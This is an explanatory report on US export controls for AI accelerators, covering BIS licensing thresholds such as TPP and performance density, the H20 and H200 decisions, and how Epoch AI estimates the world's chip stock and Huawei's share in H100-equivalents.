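# Export controls on AI chips, the global distribution of accelerators, and Huawei's share

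## AI accelerators, export licences and the unit used to count chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China and, at times, to many other countries. Exporters need permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. BIS has tightened the rules, loosened some of them and, in November 2026, extended them to chips outside China that serve Chinese companies over a network. Meanwhile Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, has become China's leading designer of AI chips with its Ascend line. Measuring the effect of the controls requires counting the chips that China makes, buys, smuggles in and rents abroad. Because the chips differ greatly in computing power, the count needs a common unit. It also needs a clear definition of what it means for a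 country to "have" a chip.

### The chip and the companies behind it

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of that arithmetic is multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers, and most of the steps do not depend on one another. An accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units that can do these steps at the same time, while an ordinary processor does a few at a time. Nvidia developed its accelerators from its graphics chips for video games. Its H100, part of the Hopper generation, came out in 2022 at about $34,000, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. A chip from the next generation, Blackwell, draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. The largest AI projects use tens or hundreds of thousands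 of such chips.

Three parts of the hardware matter for export controls. The first is the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. Its computing power depends on its size and on how densely the factory can print transistors. According to Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei's chips, a single die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres. Designers now put several dies in one package to get around this limit, as in Blackwell, which has two.

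High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the logic die and supplies it with data. It consists of stacked memory dies, connected to the logic die by thousands of very short wires, and is the most expensive component of an accelerator. Its speed matters more when a language model writes an answer than when it reads the question. Reading takes a lot of arithmetic and relatively little memory traffic. Writing takes relatively little arithmetic, but the chip has to fetch the model's stored numbers again and again, so a chip with slow memory is idle much of the time. Huawei sells its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, in two versions with the same computing silicon. One moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second and is meant for reading prompts, while the other moves 4 and is meant for work that depends more on memory speed.

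The links between chips also matter, because training a large model takes tens of thousands of accelerators, and a chip sits idle while it waits for another's results. Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 chips in one rack with fast connections. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascends across 16 racks, using more chips because each one is weaker. Epoch AI considers linking chips arguably the area where Huawei is most competitive with Nvidia.

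Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD design accelerators for sale. Google designs its TPU, and Amazon its Trainium, largely for their own data centres, where they also rent the chips to customers. All four have their chips made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all of the world's supply. The HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest features. US controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, and it now relies on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, although many of the Ascend chips it sold in 2025 still contained TSMC silicon and Korean memory.

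Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as hyperscalers) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, rent almost all of the computing power they use.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million accelerators by late 2025. That number is hard to use by itself, because one of Google's TPUv7 chips can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, while Amazon's Trainium2 manages about two thirds as many. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind most of the public figures, converts everything into H100-equivalents (H100e):

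$$\text{H100e} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip}}{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100}}$$

"8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers used in a calculation. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, so AI developers have learned to work with 8 or even 4 bits instead of 32. Epoch AI chose 8-bit precision because the major laboratories now widely use it to train and run models, and the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

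The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip of 2025, has no published 8-bit speed. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates it by assuming that it is double the 16-bit speed of 780 to 800 trillion operations per second, which gives roughly 1,500 to 1,600 trillion. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion. Dividing 1,550 trillion by that figure makes one 910C about 0.78 H100e, so 600,000 of them would be about 470,000 H100e. The database's own model, which draws each input from a range, gives 460,000 for the same number of chips.

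A newer chip can also count for less than an older one in this unit. Epoch AI puts the faster-memory version of the Ascend 950, Huawei's newest chip, at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is about half an H100, and less than the earlier 910C. The figure is lower partly because Huawei shrank each logic die from about 665 square millimetres to about 400, probably to reduce the share of dies that SMIC produces with defects. The new chip has faster memory than the 910C, but the unit doesn't measure memory speed.

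H100-equivalents (H100e) leave out memory bandwidth, the network between chips and software quality, and these determine how much of the peak speed a user gets in practice. Leaving out software favours Huawei, whose programming tools are far less mature than Nvidia's. A newer Epoch AI index that includes memory and the links between chips shows how much such factors can matter. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100e is still the unit available for most comparisons. US rules use a similar measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the numbers and usually gives similar ratios between chips.

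### Stock and flow, owner and user

The stock of accelerators, or installed base, is everything delivered and still usable at a given date. The flow is what suppliers add in a quarter or a year. Epoch AI calculates the stock by adding up past sales. It counts chips once they are ready to install, even if no data centre has switched them on, and does not subtract retired chips.

Ignoring retirements causes little error while sales grow this fast. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace had always held, the latest year's sales would make up 60% of the stock, and the latest two years' 84%. The same growth quickly reduces the share of a country that cannot buy chips. If a country holds a tenth of the world's stock and adds nothing for a year while the total grows 2.5-fold, its share falls to 4%, even though it has lost no chips.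 Interpreting a figure for "China's share" therefore requires knowing its date and whether it refers to the stock or to new sales.

A country's chip count also depends on whether chips are assigned by owner, location or user. For example, a Singaporean cloud company might own a rack of Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and rent it to an AI developer in Beijing. Customs records, the basis of Epoch AI's estimates of chip imports, would place the chips in Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks ownership, not use, so its total for China excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and it also excludes smuggled chips. No public dataset of this kind would list the rack under China, even though the developer there benefits from it.

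Whether an advanced chip needs an export licence can now depend on the country where it will be located and on where the recipient's ultimate parent company is headquartered. Since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it can also depend on who will use a large amount of the chip's computing power remotely.

### Licences, the Entity List and foreign-made goods

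An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. Under the American system, which rests mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a company may need a licence to send an item out of the United States, to "reexport" it from one foreign country to another, or to hand it to someone else within the same foreign country. Whether it needs one depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

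A licence requirement stops short of a ban, and its effect depends largely on the policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announces for reviewing applications. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that started the present controls, set a "presumption of denial" for most applications to send advanced chips to China, meaning that BIS would refuse them unless the applicant showed a reason to approve. In January 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review, subject to conditions, so sellers still had to apply but now had a prospect of approval.

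The Entity List restricts exports to particular recipients. It names companies, institutes and people (and some addresses) that the US government reasonably believes to be involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities against US national security or foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security first published it in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and the grounds for listing have widened considerably since. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decide who goes on it. Each entry specifies which items need a licence, and these can include items that other buyers can get without one. Huawei has been on the list since 2019.

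Subsidiaries are a weak spot in the restrictions on listed companies. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It then suspended the rule for a year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

Export controls that covered only goods made in America would achieve little, because TSMC makes most accelerators in Taiwan and could ship them to China without sending them through the United States. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US export law to some products made abroad. A product meets the rule's first condition if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Advanced chip factories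 depend on American tools, so their chips usually meet this condition. The second condition concerns the kind of product, its destination or the parties to the deal. A Taiwanese factory may thus need permission from the US government to fill a Chinese customer's order for a controlled chip, even though neither company is American.

BIS had already used this rule to restrict Huawei's access to US software and technology, as the legal publisher JD Supra noted when the 2022 controls came out. Those controls added two new versions of the rule, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers, and broadened an existing version for 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List. The version for advanced chips now applies to shipments anywhere in the world. BIS kept that worldwide scope in November 2026 when it repealed most of the rule on AI exports that the Biden administration had issued in its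 last days. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the decision to keep that scope as part of a major development.

### What the controls are for

The official reasons for the controls are mainly military. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning and decisions, improve autonomous systems, and design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. China pursues "military-civil fusion", a strategy of removing the barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, and BIS held that this makes it hard to tell whether goods are for civilian or military use. BIS was explaining why it also restricts Americans who help Chinese chip factories,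 but the same reasoning supports controlling chip sales to all buyers in China, not only military ones.

The controls also aim to limit China's own chip production. BIS wrote in the same rule that China's ability to make such chips at home would itself be contrary to US interests, and it restricted manufacturing equipment along with the chips. In December 2024, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, described an effort "to impair the PRC's ability to indigenize" advanced technologies that threaten US security, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

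The November 2026 rule lists more dangers, including cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation as well as weapons. It also calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, following an executive order. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also said it was committed to spreading American technology around the world for legitimate commerce, which is somewhat at odds with the rule's restrictions. Morrison Foerster's lawyers describe the purpose more broadly than BIS does, as an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, civilian as well as military, in a contest that is partly economic.

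The main objection to the controls, made by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang among others, is that they speed up the Chinese self-reliance they are meant to slow. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or another domestic supplier. If it chooses Huawei, its spending helps fund the next Ascend chip, its engineers learn Huawei's software and report faults in it, and Nvidia loses both revenue and developers who are used to its tools. Critics can point to the pause in official exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, after Washington tightened controls on it. Huawei then overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed.

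The strength of the objection depends partly on what Beijing would have done anyway. It had announced its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 well before the first of these rules. The objection also depends on whether Huawei can make more chips to fill extra orders while the controls on manufacturing equipment and memory are in force.

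## How US rules decide which chips need a licence

Entry 3A090 of BIS's list of controlled goods sets the specifications that decide whether an AI chip needs a licence. BIS created the entry in October 2022 and rewrote the test for AI chips a year later. After each version, Nvidia designed products for China that stayed under the limit.

### Total processing performance

The main number in the test is total processing performance (TPP):

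$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip can do each second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. This counts as two operations on data sheets, which is why the formula includes a 2. An exporter can therefore multiply the data sheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the number of bits to get the score. In a 2022 example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a chip reaches a score of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16 bits.

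Most accelerators can work at several precisions, and the rules use the highest score. The speed is the theoretical peak, based on the highest figure the manufacturer advertises. It excludes the gain from "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros that lets Nvidia advertise up to twice the speed. The H100's peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits gives it a TPP of 15,832.

### The October 2022 test and the A800 and H800

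Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition singled out the chips best suited to training large models. Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, the A100, narrowly met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links that run at 600 gigabytes a second. BIS probably chose the thresholds with the A100 in mind.

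A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the rule by changing one specification, and it chose to slow the links between chips. It sold China the A800, an A100 with links cut to 400 gigabytes a second, and later the H800, an H100 with links cut from 900 to 400. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the chips inside as basically identical to the originals. The H800 was also much slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but very little for AI. Its TPP was still 15,832, more than three times the threshold, but Chinese companies could buy it without a licence.

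The slower links proved only a modest handicap. BIS came to believe that these chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to an explainer by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s, and its engineers reorganised the work to make up for the limited bandwidth, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note.

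### The October 2023 test

In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the test, which was enough to restrict the A800 and H800 because both score above 4,800. Buyers could still have bought a larger number of smaller chips, each scoring below 4,800, and BIS wanted to block that too, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard in *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*.

BIS could have simply lowered the threshold. CSET thinks officials wanted to go down to 1,600 but saw that this would also catch discontinued data centre chips and gaming cards, which they had no wish to control. They added a second measure to tell new chips from old ones:

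$$\text{performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{die area in square millimetres}}$$

The area used to calculate density includes every logic die made with "non-planar" transistors, the raised kind used in chips from roughly the 16-nanometre generation onward. The whole die counts, including the small memories built into it, but separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory do not. Newer manufacturing processes and designs fit more computing into each square millimetre, so density is a rough guide to how advanced a chip is. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has a TPP of about 2,000 on 815 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.5, and the rule does not cover it. A modern chip with the same TPP on a die of 200 square millimetres would have a density of 10 and would need a licence.

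For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the Bureau of Industry and Security set these thresholds:

| Requirement for China | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Full licence | 4,800 or more | any |
| Full licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Advance notice | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Advance notice | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A row in the table covers a chip only if the chip meets both numbers in that row. If more than one row covers it, the stricter requirement applies. "Advance notice" means the exporter tells BIS about the sale and waits 25 days while BIS and other agencies review it. They can refuse the sale, so CSET calls the procedure an expedited licence. Exporters cannot use it for sales to military buyers.

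The rules are looser for gaming chips. This entry doesn't cover them below a TPP of 4,800, and above that they need only the advance notice, which is how Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card came under the rules. Manufacturers can't avoid the thresholds by mounting several weaker chips on one circuit board, because the rules add together the scores of all the chips on the board.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries besides China and Macau, by CSET's count, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. BIS also began to require licences for companies with headquarters in China or a Chinese parent, wherever the chips were going. Under that rule, an H100 going to a French cloud company's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia would probably get a licence, but one going to an Alibaba subsidiary there probably would not.

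### How the thresholds shaped the H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scores 2,368. The table compares it and four other chips with the 2023 thresholds, using the manufacturers' speeds without sparsity. The die area for Huawei's Ascend 910B is an estimate, based on the assumption that its die is the same size as each of the two dies in the later 910C.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | 2023 result |
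|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | full licence |
| H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | full licence |
| H800 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | full licence |
| H20 | 148 at 16 bits | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | free |
| Ascend 910B | 320 at 16 bits | 5,120 | about 665 | about 7.7 | full licence |

The H20 is physically an H100 with much of its computing circuitry switched off. This lowers its TPP but not its die area, so its density also falls, to 2.9. That is below the 3.2 at which a chip with this TPP would need advance notice.

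A data centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more falls outside the rule only if its density is below 1.6, which takes at least 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. A single die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so a one-die chip needed a TPP below 2,400 to be exported without any paperwork. Nvidia's H20 came within 1.4% of that limit.

The 2023 formula did not limit memory or link speed, so Nvidia could keep both high. The H20 has 15% of the H100's computing power, but its memory moves about 4 terabytes a second against the H100's 3.35, and its links match the H100's 900 gigabytes a second. The fast memory made the H20 much better at running models than its TPP suggests, though it was a poor chip for training. The 2022 threshold had instead led to chips with strong arithmetic and slow links.

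Huawei had no reason to keep the Ascend 910B below the licensing threshold, since it sells mainly in China and was already on the Entity List. The threshold still affects Chinese designers who use foreign factories. If a Chinese company used American design software, as most do, it needs a licence to send a foreign factory the design files for a chip above the limits. BIS also told factories to investigate any order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory.

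### The H20 decisions of 2025

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. BIS did this without changing its published thresholds, because it can require a licence for a specific product by notifying the company directly. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two, features that the 2023 formula had left out.

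The government reversed course within months. Nvidia announced in July that officials had assured it of licences, and BIS began granting them in August. The licence requirement remained, but the government was now willing to approve applications. Nvidia told investors in August that officials expected 15% or more of the revenue from licensed H20 sales in return, but that the government had not published a regulation requiring this payment.

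### The guidance on using Ascend chips

Between those two decisions, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned to the chips that Chinese companies might buy instead. On 13 May 2025 it issued *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*, which warns that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D could break American law. At the same time, it announced that it would not enforce the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, as the law firm Wiley reported in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*.

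General Prohibition 10, an older provision, forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, use or service an item subject to US export law while knowing of a violation connected with it. BIS reasons that the foreign direct product rule probably covers any Chinese chip above the 3A090 limits. If so, someone probably needed a US licence to send the design files to the factory, and another to send the finished chips back to the designer. Involving certain companies on the Entity List would also have required a licence. Unless BIS granted those licences, the chip is probably the product of a violation. A company that uses it risks fines or loss of export privileges, and the people responsible could go to prison.

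BIS exempts people who obtain a chip only to test it or take it apart. Everyone else should ask the supplier for proof that the licences exist. The guidance probably has its greatest effect on what counts as "knowledge", because a company that buys an Ascend 910C after May 2025 can hardly claim ignorance. This should worry a cloud company in the Gulf or South-East Asia that also wants Nvidia chips. A Chinese company has much less to lose if it does no business with America and already buys Ascends because it cannot get anything better.

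### The January 2026 rule on the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and the policy also covered AMD's comparable MI325X. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026 and set the conditions for case-by-case review of licence applications. The 2023 thresholds still determine which chips need a licence. The H200 has the same computing silicon as the H100 and the same TPP of 15,832, which is far above those thresholds.

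To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second and qualifies easily. The MI325X has a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes a second and a TPP of roughly 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit just high enough to include it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips exceed both limits. Nvidia had been free to maximise memory bandwidth in the H20, but the rules now limit that too.

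Under a volume condition, the total computing power of a given model exported to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may be at most 50% of what American customers have received of the same model since its launch. The introduction to the rule describes the limit in terms of products shipped, which is equivalent for a single model. If American customers had received a million units, China and Macau could receive up to 500,000. The quantities of H20s and H200s actually sold depend as much on Beijing's decisions as on Washington's.

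Chips like the A800 and H20 cannot use the new route because of this condition and the requirement that a chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. A chip designed only for China has no American sales, so a limit of half its American sales would be zero. Nvidia could still sell a chip that stays below the 2023 thresholds, unless BIS singled it out as it did the H20.

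The exporter must also show that the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States, although it may test only a sample of the chips. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the deal. It confirms the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth and capacity, and link speed.

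The rules also set conditions on the customer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe the site's security and list any intended remote users who are based in, or have a parent company in, China or seven other countries. A Chinese cloud company that buys the chips must screen its own customers. Without BIS's agreement, it may not give a model's weights (the stored numbers that training produces) to users not named in the application.

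These last promises are the hardest to check. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) point out that a buyer can redirect chips after import and that shell companies can hide who benefits. Testing in a US laboratory can confirm a chip's speed but not who will be using it in Shenzhen a year later. BIS expected the change to add only about 100 licence applications a year, although a single application can cover many chips.

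Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the policy in a BIS press release, arguing that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". That goal differs from limiting China's computing power, and the two conflict if the chips go to companies that would otherwise not have had enough.

### Where the 25% payment comes from

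The legal basis for the 25% payment that Trump announced is a tariff on imported semiconductors under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. The BIS rule does not mention the payment, but Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the rule. ABC News describes the payment as a share of the proceeds and reports that Trump called it a tariff, while JD Supra describes it as a fee for the government.

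TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but the export rule requires those bound for China to be tested in the United States. Nvidia therefore has to import them first, and Tang and Tran explain that the government collects its 25% tariff at that point. Shipping directly from Taiwan is hardly an alternative, because BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences for exports to China from abroad, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the chips are routed through the United States and taxed as imports. The tariff applies to the value declared at import, so it may not equal exactly a quarter of what the Chinese customer pays.

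As of early December 2026, no rule appears to have replaced the October 2023 thresholds or the arrangement for H200-class chips, and BIS still presumes denial of licence applications for faster chips.

### How large a gap the thresholds create

Del Sozzo and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measured how far the thresholds set back buyers who depend on legal imports. They collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data centre chips released from the mid-2000s to 2025 and calculated each chip's TPP. They then used die area and link speed to determine which chips each version of the rules would allow. For each year, they compared the highest TPP on the American market with the highest that Nvidia could export. The chip with the highest TPP on the American market at the end of the period was the B300, a Blackwell chip with a TPP of about 56,000, judging by their ratios.

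| Rules in force | Best exportable Nvidia chip | B300's lead in TPP |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | H800 | 3.54 times |
| October 2023 | H20 | 23.6 times |
| With H200 sales allowed | H200 | 3.54 times |

The paper labels the middle row "2025", after the last revision of the entry, but the thresholds for logic chips date from October 2023. The first and last rows match because the H800 and H200 have the same peak speed. Measured by peak speed, allowing the H200 returned the controls to where they were before BIS closed the A800 and H800 loophole, although Chinese buyers now need a licence and the H200 has full-speed links.

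Much of the 23.6-fold gap opened after Nvidia introduced the H20. The H100 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, which was roughly the gap at the time, and the B300 has 3.54 times the TPP of the H100. A fixed threshold gets stricter each year without any action from BIS, as long as the best American chips keep improving. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's top chips has doubled about every 1.4 years, according to the same paper.

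The size of the gap also depends on the precision. TPP uses each chip's best score, and the B300 scores best with 4-bit numbers, for which Nvidia optimised it. With 8-bit numbers, the B300 performs roughly 4,500 trillion operations a second, about 15 times the H20's 296 trillion.

Comparing single chips also reveals little about cost, since a buyer can make up for a weak chip by buying more of them. Del Sozzo and colleagues therefore compared TPP per dollar too. On that measure the B300 was 5.16 times better than the H20 and is 2.57 times better than the H200, so a Chinese buyer now gets about twice as much computing power for the same money. These figures are less certain than the ones for speed because Nvidia rarely publishes prices for its data centre chips, and the researchers had to leave about a third of the chips out of their price analysis.

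The calculation assumes that the controls work and that nobody outside their reach sells a comparable chip. Huawei's 910C weakens the second assumption. Its 16-bit speed gives it a TPP of about 12,500 to 12,800, more than five times that of the H20. For a Chinese company that could get enough 910Cs, the B300's lead was about 4.4 times, even while the H20 was the best legal import. How many companies could get enough depended on supply, which the thresholds don't measure.

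## How the world's accelerators are counted and where they are

Nobody keeps a register of AI chips. Nvidia knows how many it has sold and TSMC how many it has made, but neither publishes regular counts, and no authority tracks servers after they leave the factory. American policymakers are increasingly interested in checking where chips are, but mainly to catch smugglers (Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, CSET, October 2026). For now, anyone who wants to know how many accelerators exist has to estimate the number from company accounts, analysts' reports and trade statistics.

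Epoch AI publishes three datasets on AI chips. AI Chip Sales, released in January 2026, estimates how many chips the main designers have sold. AI Chip Owners followed in April and divides those chips among companies. AI Chip Imports, released on 27 October 2026, uses customs records to estimate which countries the chips ended up in. The owners data takes its totals from the sales data, so any error in those totals carries over. The imports data is a useful check on both because it comes from different records.

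### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Most of the world's AI computing power comes from Nvidia chips, so the sales estimate depends mainly on Nvidia. For each model and each quarter, Epoch AI calculates:

$$\text{chips sold} = \frac{\text{computing revenue} \times \text{the model's share of it}}{\text{average price of the model}}$$

Revenue is the most reliable of the three inputs. Nvidia reports its quarterly revenue from data-centre computing products separately from networking equipment. This revenue was $11.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 and $102.3 billion two years later. In the next three quarters, up to October 2025, it was $111 billion. A few percent of this comes from software and rented computing, which the researchers subtract.

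Nvidia does not regularly publish the split between chip models, so the researchers estimate it from what its executives tell investors. For the quarter that ended in April 2025, for example, Nvidia said that Blackwell chips brought in nearly 70% of computing revenue. When the executives don't distinguish between two similar chips, such as the H100 and H200, the researchers count them together.

Prices are the weakest input, because Nvidia negotiates them privately. The researchers collect press reports and analysts' estimates and set a range for each chip:

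| Chip | Period | Assumed price |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H20 | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | since late 2024 | $33,000–42,000 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | since mid-2025 | $38,000–49,000 |

The ranges are wide partly because Nvidia sells some of its chips inside complete servers, which cost more. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s sells for about 38% more than the eight chips alone. But companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most servers, so Nvidia receives only some of that extra money.

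For example, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s, its chip for the Chinese market, in spring 2025. At an average price of about $11,400, that is roughly 400,000 chips. Each H20 has 15% of an H100's computing power, so together they add about 60,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) to the stock.

### Checking the method against Nvidia's own totals

Jensen Huang gave outsiders a rare chance to test the method in late 2025. He said that Nvidia had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, for a total of $100 billion, not counting China. The average price was therefore $25,000, and dividing the revenue by that price gives the number of chips:

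$$\frac{\$100\ \text{billion}}{\$25{,}000\ \text{per chip}} = 4\ \text{million chips}$$

Epoch AI arrives at a similar number from different inputs. It estimates from the accounts that Hopper chips brought in about $126 billion outside China, which at an average price of about $30,000 implies 4.2 million chips. At $25,000 each, the same revenue would imply 5 million, which Huang probably would not have rounded down to 4 million. An error of a few thousand dollars in the average price can therefore change the estimate by most of a million chips.

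Huang also gave a total of 6 million for Blackwell, but he was counting each of the two dies in a package, so the number of chips is 3 million. The table compares his totals with the full model's results, both up to October 2025 and excluding China.

| Generation | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's statement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
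| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

The two errors nearly cancel out in the number of chips but not in computing power, because one Blackwell chip counts as well over two H100s. The model's total in H100e is about 7% below Nvidia's figures. The researchers may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or assumed too high a price for Blackwell. Nvidia may also have sold more of the cheaper Blackwell versions than the researchers assumed. Those versions are less powerful, so the shortfall in H100e would then be smaller than 7%.

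The close match for Hopper doesn't fully confirm the estimate, because the researchers had raised their Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly to fit Huang's statement. They describe no such adjustment for Blackwell, so the 15% gap there is probably the better guide to how far off the method can be for a single generation. Huang's totals also exclude China, so they can't be used to test the estimates for the H800 and H20, which matter most for China's share.

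### Other designers, and what the count leaves out

Epoch AI uses the same revenue method for AMD. Google doesn't sell its TPUs as Nvidia sells its chips, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom, the American chip designer that handles the TPUs' physical design and orders them from TSMC. It divides that amount by a price per chip, based on the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. Amazon has disclosed a volume for its Trainium2. For Huawei's Ascends, Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates of the number of chips. It has also added Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer whose 2025 annual report states how many units it made and sold.

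The results are therefore rough, and Epoch AI says most of its 90% confidence intervals extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central estimate. It is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon.

The count excludes Nvidia's chips for self-driving cars and its gaming cards, which some AI researchers use. It also assumes no sales of the L40, a less powerful data centre chip, which slightly inflates the number of H100s. The sales data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers. The missing years make little difference to the world total because the stock is growing so fast. They could matter somewhat more for China, where older chips make up a larger share of companies' stock.

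Chips are also sold well before they are first used. Epoch AI explains that Nvidia and other vendors record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. The assembler then has to build and ship the server, and the owner may need further weeks or months to install it. If three months pass between sale and first use while the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, about a fifth of the chips in the count are not yet running. Chips still in Nvidia's own warehouses don't count as sold.

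### How large the stock is and how fast it grows

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which launched the sales data in January 2026, put the world's total at more than 15 million H100e. Epoch AI's April release of the owners data implies a total of about 20 million by the end of 2025, since it estimated that Google held around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total.

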